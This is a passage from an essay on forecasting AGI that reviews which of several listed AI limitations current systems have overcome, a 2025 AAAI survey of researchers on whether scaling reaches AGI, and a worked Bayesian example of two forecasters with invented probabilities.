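| Visual question answering: answering open questions about a picture | Mostly, though GPT-5 still trailed people on spatial questions | A modest addition that turns images into vectors |
| Active learning: exploring and learning without direction | Partly; Astra mastered unfamiliar games, but their rules were fixed | No new network design that is public; the harness helped |
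| Efficient learning: learning from little data | Partly; models do it within the context window but not in their weights | Unknown |
| Continual learning: learning as new data arrives | Partly, through notes and narrow products such as Cursor's | Unknown; lasting changes to the weights remain experimental |

Systems have largely overcome five of the eight limitations, and only the one involving pictures clearly required a new component. This supports researchers who expected scale and training to be enough. Variable binding is the most interesting case because it was one of the three canaries on Cremer and Whittlestone's map. Systems seem to have acquired it without anyone announcing it and without a symbolic component, and most other abilities on the list did not follow all at once.

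There are two reasons not to read too much into this. The transformer already existed when Cremer held her interviews, so the experts were partly listing things that nobody had yet tried at a large enough scale. And although training for reasoning added no new part to the architecture, it was a new idea, and many of the pessimists had predicted that new ideas would be needed.

The three limitations that systems have only partly overcome all involve learning from new experience, as Patel would expect. This supports Patel's view less than it seems to, because the three overlap. A system that could learn efficiently from a few events would already have much of what it needs to learn continually.

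The scores barely affect Byrnes's argument, because he expects language models to do well at many things that people can specify and test, but to fail at long projects that nobody has set up for them. Cremer and Whittlestone's list has little about such projects. Its closest entry is the ability to cope with irregular environments where rewards are unclear and feedback is slow.

### What AI researchers said in 2025

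In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey that asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The survey accompanied the society's *Future of AI Research*, a report by a panel of 24 senior researchers. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 475 people responded, 67% from universities and 19% from companies. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

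The question in this survey covered all current approaches, though reports often present the answer as a verdict on language models. The question was also limited to scaling those approaches up, which excludes new training methods and added parts. Someone who thought that a transformer with better memory would reach human level could reasonably have answered "unlikely".

More people agree with Marcus than one might think from debates about chatbots. According to The Decoder, 60% of survey respondents expected that at least half of the methods needed for human-like thinking would be symbolic. They answered before GPT-5 and the strongest results on planning puzzles, so some may have changed their minds.

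Byrnes guesses that opinion is almost the opposite among people who work on AI safety and governance, with more than 95% of them treating language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. This is one person's impression, but the contrast is plausible. People who believe that current systems will soon become dangerous have more reason to enter the field, while academics often work on alternatives that scaling would make unnecessary. Neither group is a neutral sample, so the 76% is better evidence that experts are divided than of who is right.

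### How one advance can produce different forecasts

Suppose a company releases a language model that keeps learning from its users across many kinds of work. Mara and Tom both start with a 10% probability that a capability jump will follow within two years. Mara thinks continual learning is the only missing part, while Tom agrees with Byrnes that a jump will come from a different kind of system. The percentages below are invented.

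| | Mara | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing this advance if a jump is near | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of seeing it if a jump is not near | 10% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio | 6 | 1 |
| Probability of a jump before the advance | 10% | 10% |
| Probability of a jump after the advance | 40% | 10% |

Both have reasoned correctly from their own assumptions. Tom can admire the product and think it will make a lot of money without changing his forecast, because he would expect to see such a product just as often if no jump were coming.

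Their reactions could reverse the following year. Suppose a small laboratory shows that a brain-like program can invent a simple language, although it can't do any useful work. Tom might think this result is 50 times as likely if a jump is near than if it isn't, which would raise his estimate of the chance of a near jump from 10% to 85%. Mara might consider it just another curious experiment and leave her estimate unchanged.

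An observer who isn't sure which of them is right can combine their views. If she gives each view a 50% chance before the company's release, her probability of the advance is 40% if a jump is near (the average of 60% and 20%) and 15% if not. The likelihood ratio is 40/15, or about 2.7, so the advance raises her probability of a jump from 10% to 23%.

What happens next should also change how much she trusts each view. The advance was slightly more probable on Tom's assumptions (20% overall, against 15% on Mara's), so her confidence in Mara's view first falls from 50% to 43%. It then drops to 33% if two years pass without a jump, or rises to 75% if a jump follows. Mara and Tom could learn from the outcome in the same way, but only if they wrote down their percentages before the release. Otherwise, each could claim afterwards to have expected the result.
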